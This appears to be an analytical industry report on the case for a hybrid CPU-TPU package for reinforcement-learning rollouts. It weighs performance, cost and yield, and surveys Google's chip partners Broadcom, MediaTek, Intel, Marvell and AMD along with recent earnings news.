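Take a coding rollout of 32,000 tokens. Software stores each token as a number of 4 bytes, so the whole text is 128 kilobytes. Over PCIe it takes

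$$\frac{128{,}000}{64 \times 10^9} = 2 \text{ microseconds}$$

If the tool call then runs for a second, an infinitely fast link would shorten it by one part in 500,000. The actual gain would be even smaller, because the software normally has to send only the newest tokens. A 20-millisecond network exchange adds 2 per cent to the call, and a host on the board could avoid part of that delay. Moving the cores from the board into the package would save no noticeable time.

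Suppose a robot simulator needs 50 microseconds per step and sends the model a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels each time. At three bytes per pixel, each image is 0.92 megabytes. Assume also that the fixed delay is 10 microseconds over the network and 2 microseconds over every other connection, including the one inside the package, because most of the delay comes from software.

| Place of the CPU | Transfer (microseconds) | Whole step (microseconds) | Steps per second |
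|---|---|---|---|
| Another server | 36.9 | 96.9 | 10,300 |
| Same board, PCIe 5 | 14.4 | 66.4 | 15,100 |
| Same board, NVLink-C2C | 2.0 | 54.0 | 18,500 |
| Same package | 0.3 | 52.3 | 19,100 |

Here a TPU with CPU cores in its package completes 27 per cent more steps than one with a PCIe host, and 85 per cent more than one that relies on a server across the network. But it completes only 3 per cent more than one connected to its CPU by NVLink-C2C.

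The result depends heavily on image size. Research on Atari games often uses greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, which take 0.1 microseconds to send over PCIe, so it makes no real difference whether the CPU is on the board or in the package. The result also leaves out the time the model takes to compute an action. A small network that controls a robot can do this in microseconds, but a TPU 8i that has to read 86 gigabytes of weights before each action needs 10 milliseconds, and saving 14 microseconds is then a gain of 0.14 per cent.

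With many simulators, bandwidth becomes a more serious problem than delay. Software can hide the delay by having the accelerator work on another simulator while one waits, as in DeepMind's Sebulba system, but it cannot make up for a full link. A simulator that produces one image every 50 microseconds outputs 18.4 gigabytes a second. A PCIe 5 link can carry the output of three such simulators, and NVLink-C2C can carry the output of 24. At the memory speed measured above, the MI300A's CPU cores could write the images from about ten. To beat Nvidia's board-level link at this job, a hybrid TPU would need more bandwidth between its CPU dies and the HBM than the MI300A has. A simulator that consists of array arithmetic can run on the TPU itself, as in DeepMind's Anakin, and needs no link.

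### Other possible gains

**Shared memory.** Grace Hopper lets both processors address all the memory, but the CPU and GPU memories are still physically separate, and speed depends heavily on which one holds the data. Khalilov and colleagues multiplied pairs of 4-gigabyte matrices on the GPU, which reached 612 trillion operations a second with both matrices in HBM, under 60 trillion with one in the CPU's memory, and 36 trillion with both there. The MI300A avoids this slowdown because it has only one physical memory, a difference from Grace Hopper that *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) points out. A hybrid TPU on AMD's pattern would likewise spare programmers from managing which memory holds the data. That helps when a program's CPU and accelerator parts work on the same large data, but a code sandbox and a language model do not.

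**Storing attention data outside HBM.** The CPU's memory could hold the KV caches of paused rollouts. Moving the 12.5-gigabyte cache of the earlier 50,000-token rollout out of HBM takes about 0.2 seconds over PCIe 5 or 0.03 seconds over NVLink-C2C, and moving it back takes the same time. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, recalculating a deleted cache of that length takes $2 \times 10^{11} \times 50{,}000 = 10^{16}$ operations, or one second on a TPU 8i running at peak speed. So moving the cache can be worthwhile even over PCIe if the tool call is long enough.

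Offloading the KV cache is probably the best reason to want a fast connection to a CPU, and Wong and Patel say Nvidia designed Grace partly for this purpose. But the gain comes from the CPU's separate memory. If the cores in a hybrid TPU shared the HBM, as on the MI300A, Google would have to attach cheaper memory to the package or keep an ordinary host as well. Google also has to finish the software first. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) listed KV-cache offloading among the features that outside users of TPUs still needed in September.

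**Sampling.** For every new token, the model calculates a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one. The accelerator can run this program itself and send the host about a kilobyte of finished tokens per step. Google built the Collectives Acceleration Engine in TPU 8i partly to speed up sampling, so it already has a way to sample without a CPU. If a CPU did the sampling instead, it would have to read all the scores, which come to 232 megabytes per step with 290 rollouts and a vocabulary of 200,000 entries. Sending them over PCIe would take 3.6 milliseconds, and cores in the package could read them much faster.

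A host CPU that is slow to launch jobs can leave a fast accelerator idle, especially when the jobs are small. In tests of small models that read text without generating it, Vellaisamy and colleagues found that launch overhead limited Grace Hopper up to a batch size of about 32, compared with about 8 on the PCIe systems, because its GPU finished its work sooner and then had to wait. Merging many small jobs into a few large ones would help far more than shortening the link between the CPU and the accelerator. They estimated that, under ideal conditions, merging could make one model 6.8 times as fast and another 2.7 times as fast.

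TPU software already works largely this way, because Google's compiler turns a whole inference step into one program. The remaining overhead is often in the software itself. Ibarra and colleagues describe a test on Ironwood in which Google prepared request data only for the users present, instead of for the maximum number. This cut a scheduling overhead from 283 to 97 microseconds and raised throughput by 8 per cent. Moving the CPU could not save 186 microseconds, because starting a job takes less than three.

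**Power and boards.** The power needed to move data is a common argument for close links, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Grace Hopper CPU Superchip design* makes it too. Between a CPU and an accelerator, though, the amounts are small. NVLink-C2C running flat out in one direction uses

$$450 \times 10^9 \times 8 \times 1.3 \times 10^{-12} = 4.7 \text{ watts}$$

The same traffic would take about 0.9 watts inside a package. That would save less than 4 watts, while the whole Grace Hopper is rated at 900 watts.

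Removing the host board would save more power, since its memory modules, power converters and network cards all draw some. This is possible, as El Capitan's nodes have no separate host CPUs. The cores in the package would then have to run the operating system and recover from faults. Google would have four times as many operating systems to maintain as with Ironwood, but a crash would stop one TPU instead of four.

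### Costs

The MI300A gives an idea of how much space the CPU cores would need. It has 228 compute units, while the MI300X, its sister product without CPU cores, has 304. AMD therefore gave up a quarter of the accelerator's computing power to fit 24 CPU cores.

The same trade might reduce performance less on a chip that mostly generates rollouts. If TPU 8i had a quarter fewer matrix units, about 220 simultaneous rollouts would keep them fully busy, down from about 290. Below about 220, the chip would generate text as fast as before. Training and reading long prompts would lose the full quarter of their speed.

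Google could keep all its matrix units and put the CPU beside them, but the HBM connects at the edges of the compute dies. If a CPU die replaced one of TPU 8i's eight HBM stacks, the chip would lose 36 gigabytes of memory and an eighth of its memory bandwidth, and it would generate text correspondingly more slowly. A larger package would have room for both but would use more of TSMC's scarce packaging capacity. Stacking the CPU on top of another die, as AMD did, would also leave the edges free, but heat from the lower die would have to escape through the upper one.

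The heat would be manageable for a few dozen cores. Arm's 128-core Phoenix processor can run at 250 to 350 watts, according to Wong and Patel, which is 2 to 2.7 watts per core, including the power used by the rest of the chip. At that rate, 24 cores would add about 50 to 65 watts, and 96 cores about 190 to 260. The extra heat would vary with the programs the sandboxes ran. If the cores and the accelerator shared a power limit, a burst of compiling could force the accelerator to slow down.

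A more basic difficulty is that the ratio of cores to TPUs can't change after the chip is made. The earlier estimates of how many cores an accelerator needs for tool calls ranged from 5 to 205, depending on the task. A chip with 64 cores would leave most of them idle at the low end and need outside servers at the high end. With separate CPU servers, a laboratory can change the ratio from one job to the next and replace the CPUs without discarding the TPUs.

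If each sandbox needed 2 gigabytes of memory, 64 of them would take 128 gigabytes, which is 44 per cent of the HBM on a TPU 8i and enough for the caches of ten long coding rollouts. Filling HBM with mostly idle copies of Linux while rollouts wait for space would be wasteful. A hybrid TPU for code would therefore almost certainly need ordinary memory as well, and the package would need connections for it.

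Each added die also lowers the yield, the share of packages that work. The TPU 8i package has 11 main parts: two compute dies, one input/output die and eight HBM stacks. If each is installed successfully 99 per cent of the time, the yield is $0.99^{11}$, or 89.5 per cent. Adding three CPU dies would reduce it to 86.9 per cent, and when a package fails, its expensive HBM can be lost too. Faults within a CPU die are easier to tolerate. Google's first Axion die appears to have 81 cores, of which Google sells at most 72, so a die with a few faulty cores is still usable.

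Bonding dies on top of one another is the riskier step. Intel used its own version of the technique in Clearwater Forest, a 288-core server processor, and blamed the integration for a delay from late 2025 to the first half of 2026. Wong and Patel blamed low yields for the processor's high cost. AMD has already been through this stage, so its experience is useful even to a company with Google's resources.

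Security is another problem when the sandboxes run code that a model has just written. In 2018 researchers showed with the Spectre and Meltdown attacks that one program could read another's data through the inner workings of a shared processor. Cloud companies quickly switched off simultaneous multithreading, the feature that lets one core run two threads, and lost up to 30 per cent of performance. Separate servers keep untrusted code physically separate from the model's weights. A hybrid TPU would put the code and the weights in one package, and perhaps in the same memory, so Google would have to build and test barriers between them.

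Finally, new hardware can be fast while the software for it is slow. On Alps, Khalilov and colleagues used Nvidia's standard copying function to move data from CPU memory to HBM. It ran at 416 gigabytes a second when the HBM had been reserved through Nvidia's own method, but at only 8.7 gigabytes a second when it had been reserved through the operating system, even though the data ended up in the same physical memory. They tested an early system in 2024, and Nvidia may have fixed this since. Google would face similar software work, because its compiler normally plans a TPU's memory use in advance and would now have to allow for unpredictable programs using the same memory.

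### Nvidia's Grace and Vera

Nvidia wants many of the same gains and has so far kept the CPU in a separate package, right next to the GPUs. Its second design of this kind, Vera, arrived in 2026 with the Rubin GPU. The figures are from Wong and Patel.

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Active cores | 72 (Arm Neoverse V2) | 88 (Nvidia Olympus) |
| Threads | 72 | 176 |
| CPU memory | up to 480 GB | 1,500 GB |
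| Memory bandwidth | 500 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C, both directions together | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| GPUs per CPU | one Hopper or two Blackwells | two Rubins |

Vera's link carries 900 gigabytes a second each way. The 12.5-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would cross it in 14 milliseconds. Vera's memory could hold up to 120 such caches, far more than any HBM-only package could.

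The separate package also let Nvidia change the ratio of CPUs to GPUs without designing a new CPU. It paired each Hopper GPU with its own Grace CPU, then shared one Grace between two Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia offers its Vera CPU without GPUs too, for general computing and for coordinating agents, so it can spread the design cost over more chips. A CPU die made only for a hybrid TPU would have no such second market, though an existing AMD die would.

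Grace also shows that a fast link cannot make up for slow cores. Its Neoverse V2 cores keep a table that helps them guess which instructions come next. The table covers 32 memory regions of 2 megabytes each. Performance drops sharply once a program's code spreads over more than 24 regions, and beyond 32 the core clears the whole table. Wong and Patel blame this for slowing AI workloads on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. It may also help explain the slow job starts that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured. Nvidia went back to designing its own core for Vera, which it claims has twice the performance of Grace.

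This matters to Google because its Axion CPU uses the same Neoverse V2 core. Whether TPU hosts have the same weakness depends on the programs they run, and Google has not published comparable tests.

### Whose cores

If Google decided to put a CPU in the package, it could buy AMD's x86 cores, license newer cores from Arm or adapt its own Axion design. AMD would have a large part in the project if Google bought its cores, and possibly none otherwise.

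x86 has the advantage of compatibility. Many ready-made sandboxes and much older server software exist only in x86 versions, and a model that learns to repair such software has to run it. Google itself went back to x86 hosts for TPU 8tx, its TPU system for confidential computing. The likely reason, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, is that the security software Google has already had audited runs only on x86. A customer who wanted that protection on a hybrid TPU would have the same problem with Arm cores.

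AMD also has suitable dies. Its Venice server processor combines up to eight dies of 32 compact Zen 6 cores each, and two of these dies would cover the 51 cores in the earlier example. AMD also makes a faster 12-core die, which it uses for AI hosts. Short, dense links already connect the Venice dies to their input/output dies. Google would need a matching interface on its side, or AMD would have to change the CPU die. AMD would most likely deliver finished silicon and help test the complete package, because it does not normally license x86 cores for others to build.

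With Arm cores, Google would have a wider choice of partners. Arm licenses Neoverse as a nearly complete subsystem, with the cores and the network between them already laid out, so any capable design partner could build a chiplet from it. The newer Neoverse V3 is already in Amazon's and Microsoft's latest server processors. AMD could also do this work, since its embedded business offers Arm-based systems, but Google would have no special reason to choose it.

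An Axion-based hybrid would fit best with what Google already runs, and it would need no processor from AMD. Google's Agent Sandbox service uses Axion, according to Arm, which has an interest in promoting it. Programs prepared for that service would run on the hybrid without recompiling. But the original Axion is one large die with its own memory and PCIe connections, not a chiplet made to sit beside a TPU. The smaller 64-core N4A, which Google designed itself on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, looks like a better starting point, though Google would still have to replace many of the chip's outside connections with links to the TPU dies.

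That leaves packaging, which may well be the real attraction. SemiAnalysis mentioned it before CPU cores in the passage that Tom's Hardware quoted. Stacking dies could improve even a TPU without CPU cores. According to Wahlgren and colleagues, the cache in the dies under the MI300A's processors can deliver 17.2 terabytes a second, more than three times the speed of the HBM. On TPU 8i, the SRAM and the matrix units share limited space on the compute dies. Google could fit more of both if it moved some of the SRAM to a die underneath.

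A TPU like that would speed up rollout generation, which takes more of the time in RL than moving data to a CPU does. AMD could design the lower dies and contribute its experience in bonding them. The environments would still run on Axion hosts and ordinary servers.

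## Google's design partners and what AMD would add

By the end of August 2026, Google had four other chip companies working on TPUs or the hardware around them. Broadcom and MediaTek help design the TPUs. Intel and Marvell have agreements to develop supporting chips, and analysts expect both to do more. What AMD could add depends on what these four already do and why Google wants so many partners.

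### Broadcom

Broadcom has worked on TPUs from the start. In a securities filing of 6 April, *Form 8-K* (2026), it disclosed two new agreements with Google. Broadcom agreed to develop and supply future generations of TPUs under the first, and to supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031" under the second.

Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* describes Broadcom's role as secure until at least 2031, but Broadcom's filing uses the words "up to", which make 2031 the latest end date. The date also follows the second agreement in the filing, so it may not apply to the TPUs. Broadcom gave no volumes and did not claim to be Google's only supplier.

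According to the filing, Anthropic would also get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027, as long as Anthropic's business does well enough. By September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, had told investors that Anthropic would deploy 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, according to Broadcom's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He also expected Broadcom to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year under its agreement with Google.

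Tan credited this position to Broadcom's SerDes, its links between dies, its packaging and its record of getting TPUs into production without a second tape-out to fix mistakes. He was promoting his company, but its sales suggest that customers agree. Its quarterly AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, and about 27 per cent of that, or $4.5 billion, came from networking.

Broadcom's main networking product is Tomahawk 6, a switch chip that can carry about 100 terabits a second between servers. The company has already sent the finished design of a successor with twice the capacity for manufacturing. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said on the same call that even large cloud companies that bought their accelerators elsewhere were using Tomahawk 6. Racks of AMD-designed TPUs could therefore still contain a lot of Broadcom hardware, as AMD's own Helios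 racks do.

### MediaTek

MediaTek, best known for phone processors, does less of the work on its TPUs than Broadcom does. Google designs the compute die and MediaTek provides the input/output die, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). Google also buys the HBM for these chips. Broadcom works on a turnkey basis, buying the memory and delivering a finished chip.

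MediaTek's TPU orders were still a rumour in December 2025. TechNode's *MediaTek reportedly secures major orders for two generations of Google TPUs* (2025) called the first chip v7e and noted that MediaTek would not comment. That chip was apparently the one Google launched in April as part of its eighth generation.

Sources disagree about which of the two eighth-generation chips MediaTek worked on. Tom's Hardware and heise online credit Broadcom with TPU 8t and MediaTek with TPU 8i. Tan said in September that Broadcom was shipping TPU 8i and that 8t was MediaTek's. He is almost certainly right, since he runs Broadcom, and Counterpoint Research had also matched MediaTek with 8t in April.

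The confusion probably comes from the packages' sizes. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* assigns Broadcom the package with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, and MediaTek the one with one compute die and six stacks. That fits Tan's account, but the article calls the larger chip 8t, while ServeTheHome's Hot Chips report shows that it is 8i. People often assume that the chip with more compute dies is for training, according to a SemiAnalysis post summarised in PulseAugur's *SemiAnalysis clarifies TPU v8i's role, emphasizing memory bandwidth over die count*.

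Tan pointed out that Broadcom's chip was shipping first even though work on MediaTek's had begun earlier. This is some evidence that MediaTek is slower, but the chips are different and Tan stands to benefit from the comparison.

MediaTek's role in the ninth TPU generation has only been reported so far. One chip, Humufish, would again combine a Google compute die with MediaTek's input/output die. A second chip, Triggerfish, is more relevant to the AMD plan. Mujtaba's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish," Fusing CPU and Compute Die* cites the research firm FundaAI and describes a CPU die in the same package as the main compute die. TweakTown's *Google taps MediaTek to build its next Triggerfish TPU chip* reports that MediaTek has the exclusive order.

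If these reports are right, Google is already developing a hybrid TPU without AMD, a generation before v10. That would support SemiAnalysis's statement that Google wants CPU cores in the package, but weaken the argument that Google needs AMD to get them. The CPU in Triggerfish would also reportedly have a different purpose, managing switches between training and inference. Mujtaba doesn't give the number of cores or say who designed them, and his article repeats the mix-up over 8t and 8i.

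### Intel

Intel's confirmed work concerns the servers around TPUs. On 9 April, Intel (2026) and Google announced that Google would keep using Intel's Xeon CPUs and that the two companies would develop more custom infrastructure processing units (IPUs). Based on SiliconANGLE's (2026) description, IPUs do much the same job as AMD's Pensando chips, so AMD would add little there. On 22 April, Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs, with Axion hosts instead of Intel ones.

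Analysts also expect Intel to package Humufish with EMIB-T. In April, Counterpoint Research described this as a MediaTek proposal that was still going through qualification, with mass production starting no earlier than late 2027.

The main risk is yield. The supply-chain analyst Kuo reported in *Ming-Chi Kuo on Intel's EMIB-T packaging for Google TPU v8e (Humufish)* that 90 per cent of packages had worked in Intel's validation tests. Ordinary packaging achieves more than 98 per cent, and TSMC has set 98 per cent as its starting target for large CoWoS packages in 2026. Kuo thought that raising the yield from 90 to 98 per cent would be harder than reaching 90. In a run of a million packages, 100,000 would fail at a 90 per cent yield and 20,000 at 98 per cent. If each failure wasted $5,000 worth of dies and memory, the difference would be $400 million.

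Intel might also manufacture some of the silicon. An analyst cited in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* (Shilov, 2026) thinks Google's volumes could push the company towards Intel's factories. Mujtaba mentions claims of up to 3 million Intel-made TPUs, but also cites analysts who expect TSMC to keep making the dies while Intel packages them.

AMD has unusual experience in bonding dies on top of one another. EMIB-T would not replace what AMD offers, because it connects dies that lie side by side.

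### Marvell

Marvell, which makes networking chips, storage chips and custom processors, was the latest to join. In April it was only in talks with Google, according to The Next Web's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* (2026). The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips* describes two projects, a TPU for inference and a memory processing unit that would run beside ordinary TPUs and take over part of their work.

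The two companies signed a commercial agreement on 29 July, which Marvell disclosed on 19 August in its *Form 8-K* (2026). The agreement covers inference accelerators, storage controllers, network interface controllers, memory interface controllers and near-memory compute (processors placed close to the memory they use). Marvell did not name individual chips, so it is unclear whether the agreement includes the April projects. The list does not include CPUs, and it does not rule out a separate project with AMD.

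On 18 August Marvell also issued Google a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, has this backwards. Hart wrote that Google issued the warrant to Marvell and described the $12.2 billion as a potential commitment to custom chips. In fact it is what Google would pay for the shares if it used the whole warrant:

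$$58{,}970{,}907 \times \$206.58 \approx \$12.2 \text{ billion}$$

Google doesn't have to buy any of the shares, and it can buy most of them only if it orders enough chips. About 1.4 million shares vest, or become available to Google, in quarterly instalments over the first year. The other 57.6 million vest in 240 instalments of about 240,000 shares, one for every $500 million of revenue that Marvell receives from custom products for Google. Product purchases are at Google's discretion and count toward vesting from the third quarter of Marvell's 2027 fiscal year to the end of fiscal 2033.

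The warrant works like a discount that grows with Marvell's share price. According to Futurum's *Marvell Attaches Across Google's TPU Stack With a Warrant Vesting Toward $120B* (2026), each part is worth about $5.6 million at $230 a share, roughly the price after the announcement. That is 1.1 per cent of the $500 million Google must spend to unlock it. At Marvell's June high of $329.88, the discount would be 5.9 per cent.

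To unlock everything, Google would have to spend $120 billion, or about $18 billion a year. Marvell's fiscal 2029 target for custom chips from all its customers is just over $10 billion, so the $120 billion is a ceiling and a poor forecast of what Google will buy. Futurum found no minimum purchase or exclusivity in the filing and expected no meaningful revenue before fiscal 2028.

### Why Google wants several partners

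Broadcom adds 15 to 20 per cent to the cost of the high-bandwidth memory it buys for TPUs, according to Counterpoint Research. If a chip carried $4,000 worth of memory, Google would save $600 to $800 per chip by buying it directly, or up to $800 million on a million chips. Bank of America's Vivek Arya estimated that using both Broadcom and MediaTek could cut the cost per chip by up to 30 per cent compared with using Broadcom alone, Tom's Hardware reported.

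Google has also put pressure on MediaTek's prices. According to Kuo, Google asked TSMC how much it could save by ordering the Humufish compute dies directly instead of through MediaTek. Kuo took this as a sign that Google, once an easy-going buyer, had become strict about costs because low cost is its advantage over Nvidia.

Talks with AMD could help Google negotiate lower prices with Broadcom or MediaTek, even if they never led to a chip. Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30 per cent on its Nvidia hardware before it deployed any TPUs, because it could threaten to switch to them.

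By December 2025, Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, with Broadcom and AMD next, according to Taiwanese press reports collected by TrendForce. TSMC planned to expand that capacity from 75,000–80,000 wafers a month to as many as 130,000 by the end of 2026. MediaTek had reportedly secured 20,000 wafers for Google's project in 2026 and might negotiate for more than 150,000 in 2027, about a tenth of TSMC's annual CoWoS output at the planned rate.

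A new partner doesn't increase TSMC's capacity, but it can bring its own capacity reservations and its own standing as a customer. Kuo ranked MediaTek third among buyers of TSMC's most advanced chips in 2025. He wrote that TSMC preferred to take the Humufish orders through MediaTek partly because MediaTek could use the wafers for other products if Google's plans changed. Intel's packaging would add capacity, but it would still depend on dies from TSMC.

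AMD is a less obvious source of capacity. It has reserved some at TSMC, but needs it for its own Instinct GPUs and server processors. Unless Google or TSMC provided more, each package AMD made for Google could mean one fewer for its own products.

Design partners can offer Google specialized skills. Marvell already sells controllers for storage and memory, which matter more when a model has to keep long conversations or rollouts available. AMD could offer x86 cores and experience with stacked dies. Google could in principle develop all of this itself, but each new team would take years to build and would compete with the main TPU for engineers.

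### Outside customers and volume

Google at first used TPUs only for its own services, later rented them out through its cloud, and now also sells some outright. In September, Ibarra and colleagues cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic would buy over 400,000 of the million or more TPUs it had committed to and rent over 600,000. They expected Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.

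Meta has signed a rental agreement that could involve 500,000 to 800,000 TPUs by 2027 if its first tests go well, according to Tom's Hardware. Apple also uses TPUs indirectly, through a version of Siri that runs on Gemini in Google's cloud. Hart wrote that Alphabet reported its first revenue from direct TPU sales in the second quarter of 2026, but the error about the warrant is a reason to treat this claim with caution.

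Outside buyers make a special version of the TPU easier to justify. Google can adapt its software to whatever chip it has, but a customer with many x86 programs or unusual simulators may want a different balance of CPU and accelerator. If several such customers placed large orders, the sales could cover the cost of designing a hybrid TPU.

Forecasts of the total vary widely:

| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
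|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts cited by Peddie | All TPUs | 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| FundaAI, according to Mujtaba | All TPUs | – | 10–11 million | – |
| Counterpoint Research | MediaTek's TPUs | 0.4 million | – | nearly 5 million |

daily.dev's *Google assembles four partner chip supply chain* gives a much higher figure of 35 million TPUs in 2028, which it attributes to Google without linking to any Google publication. That figure is hard to believe because Counterpoint Research expected MediaTek's 5 million chips to be 26 per cent of all custom AI server chips in 2028, which implies a total of about 19 million across all companies.

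The forecasts that Peddie cited now look too low. If each TPU draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the 10 gigawatts that Broadcom expects to deliver for Anthropic in 2028 would take about 6.7 million chips. That is nearly all of the 7 million forecast, leaving almost no room for Google's own use or for MediaTek's TPUs. Some of that capacity may arrive in later years, but a total of 10 to 15 million TPUs in 2028 would fit the other figures better.

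### Would AMD weaken Broadcom?

In August, investors quickly inferred that AMD would take business from Broadcom. Google had already given one of its two eighth-generation chips to MediaTek, and Tan had acknowledged that competitors could win designs at Google, according to PureSource News. In January, Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) still projected that Broadcom would hold 60 per cent of the design-partner market in 2027, but MediaTek has since raised its own target for that year from 10–15 per cent to 15–20 per cent, as TrendForce reported in August.

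AMD is badly placed to do the same because its SerDes is weaker and its CEO, Lisa Su, prefers other kinds of project. MediaTek already gives Google a cheaper alternative for ordinary TPUs.

The other interpretation is that AMD would add a specialized chip to Google's growing family. That fits better with AMD's strengths and Google's recent behaviour. Google is reportedly planning Frozen v2, and its agreement with Marvell covers several kinds of chip that work alongside TPUs. Wedbush took a similar view in August.

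A hybrid TPU could still take some sales from Broadcom, because a customer who buys one may buy fewer ordinary TPUs, but the loss would probably be small. On the earnings call, the analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated Broadcom's revenue at $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt of accelerators. If Google bought 500,000 hybrid TPUs a year at 1.5 kilowatts each, and every one replaced a Broadcom chip, Broadcom would lose 0.75 gigawatts of orders, or about $8.6 billion in sales. That is less than 4 per cent of the $230 billion in AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for its 2028 fiscal year.

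MediaTek may have more to lose. If it is already building Triggerfish, an AMD hybrid in the next generation would compete for the same job. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026), published in the trade paper DIGITIMES, described an industry debate about both companies' orders, although its headline suggests that MediaTek's role was growing.

AMD could also supply one part of a chip that Broadcom or MediaTek otherwise handles. The package would combine a CPU die from AMD, Google's own compute dies, and another partner's input/output die to connect it to the network. Neither Broadcom nor MediaTek would lose much, but three or four companies would have to agree on interfaces and on who pays when a finished package fails.

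### AMD's conflict of interest

Unlike Broadcom and MediaTek, AMD sells a direct competitor to the TPU. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD's MI455X is much faster on paper than either of Google's new chips, with 40 petaflops using four-bit numbers compared with 12.6 for TPU 8t. Google competes through price, software and the number of chips it can connect.

The two companies also compete for the same customers. Meta has agreed to deploy AMD's GPUs while it tries out TPUs. OpenAI also has an agreement with AMD, which includes warrants on up to 160 million AMD shares that vest as OpenAI deploys 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to Futurum. A better TPU for reinforcement learning would help both customers negotiate with AMD.

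Chip companies often accept conflicts like this. Broadcom designs accelerators for Google, OpenAI and Meta. Marvell sold preferred shares to Nvidia in March (Marvell, 2026), four months before it signed with Google. Google rents out Nvidia's GPUs alongside its own TPUs and buys AMD's server processors. But Broadcom doesn't sell a general-purpose accelerator, so Google can show it future TPU designs with less risk. With AMD, Google would have to worry that its plans could influence the next Instinct GPU, even if AMD kept its TPU and Instinct teams apart.

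AMD's income from the chip would depend mostly on how much of it AMD supplies. The estimates below again assume 500,000 hybrid TPUs a year. The first two prices are illustrative, and the third comes from applying Rasgon's estimate for Broadcom to a chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts.

| AMD's part | Revenue per TPU | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| CPU dies only | $1,000 | $0.5 billion |
| CPU dies, lower dies and help with bonding | $4,000 | $2 billion |
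| Everything Broadcom usually supplies | about $17,000 | $8.6 billion |

Rasgon's figure includes networking, so the last row tends to overstate AMD's potential revenue. But Tan replied that not all of the announced gigawatts would ship within the period, so Broadcom's actual revenue per gigawatt may be higher. Even the smallest estimate would be worthwhile for AMD, at about an eighth of its 2025 gaming revenue.

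AMD risks losing Instinct GPU sales to hybrid TPUs. If AMD earns $20,000 per GPU, the $500 million in extra revenue from supplying only the TPU's CPU dies equals the revenue from 25,000 GPUs. AMD would lose revenue overall if more than one in 20 hybrid TPUs replaced a GPU that it would otherwise have sold. If AMD earned $4,000 per TPU, the limit would be one in five.

This comparison gives AMD a reason to refuse the project only if refusing would stop the chip. It probably wouldn't, since Google could use Arm cores and another design partner. AMD would then lose the same GPU sales and earn nothing from the TPU. Refusing makes more sense if the chip needs AMD's skill in stacking to be competitive, because Google would have more trouble finding that elsewhere.

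Selling Google a finished CPU die would cause the least trouble, because Google would have to share little more than the interface and the power and heat limits. Stacking Google's compute dies on AMD's lower dies would earn AMD more, but AMD's engineers would need to know where the TPU gets hot, how it uses memory and when Google plans to launch it.

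## Google's and AMD's chip news, September to December 2026

Neither Google nor AMD was known to have publicly confirmed or denied the v10 project by 5 December 2026. SemiAnalysis had not publicly followed up on its note either, and offered its v10 estimates only to paying clients. The companies' chip news in this period was about AMD's host CPUs, a larger version of TPU 8i, and the possible dates of the next two TPU generations.

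### AMD's third-quarter results

On 3 November AMD reported quarterly revenue of $13.38 billion, up 45 per cent from a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). Data-centre revenue rose 97 per cent to $8.5 billion (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). These figures imply that total revenue grew by about $4.15 billion and data-centre revenue by about $4.19 billion. The data-centre business, whose main products are EPYC processors and Instinct GPUs, therefore accounted for all of AMD's growth, while revenue from the rest of the company fell slightly. Gaming revenue, which includes console chips, fell 40 per cent (TechSpot, 2026, *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth*).

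AMD expects total revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027 and server CPU revenue to double, according to *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网. If revenue outside data centres stayed flat, 80 per cent growth would raise the data-centre share of revenue from 64 to about 80 per cent. A TPU begun in 2026 could hardly bring in chip sales by 2027, so AMD's forecast doesn't depend on one.

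Neither Kovar nor Wheatley reports that anyone on the earnings call mentioned Google's TPUs or AMD designing an AI chip for a customer. 东方财富网 lists the main topics as supply, the weak PC market and the accounting for customers' warrants. All three could have missed a passing remark, but they are unlikely to have missed an announcement that AMD was designing a TPU. Su named Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle as lead customers for the MI455X and Helios, but not Google.

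Su said OpenAI had chosen Turin, the fifth generation of EPYC, as the host CPU for its first custom accelerator platforms. OpenAI designs the accelerator and is developing it with Broadcom, so AMD is supplying only the CPU.

AMD also launched Helion, a CPU-only rack design. One rack holds up to 144 Venice processors, with about 37,000 cores and nearly 74,000 threads. DeepSeek ran up to 380,000 sandboxes on fewer cores, roughly 30,000. Even at the earlier example's generous ratio of 51 cores per accelerator, one rack would serve about 720 accelerators. The first Helion systems were due before the end of 2026, so a lab short of CPUs for RL can buy them years before any hybrid TPU could arrive.

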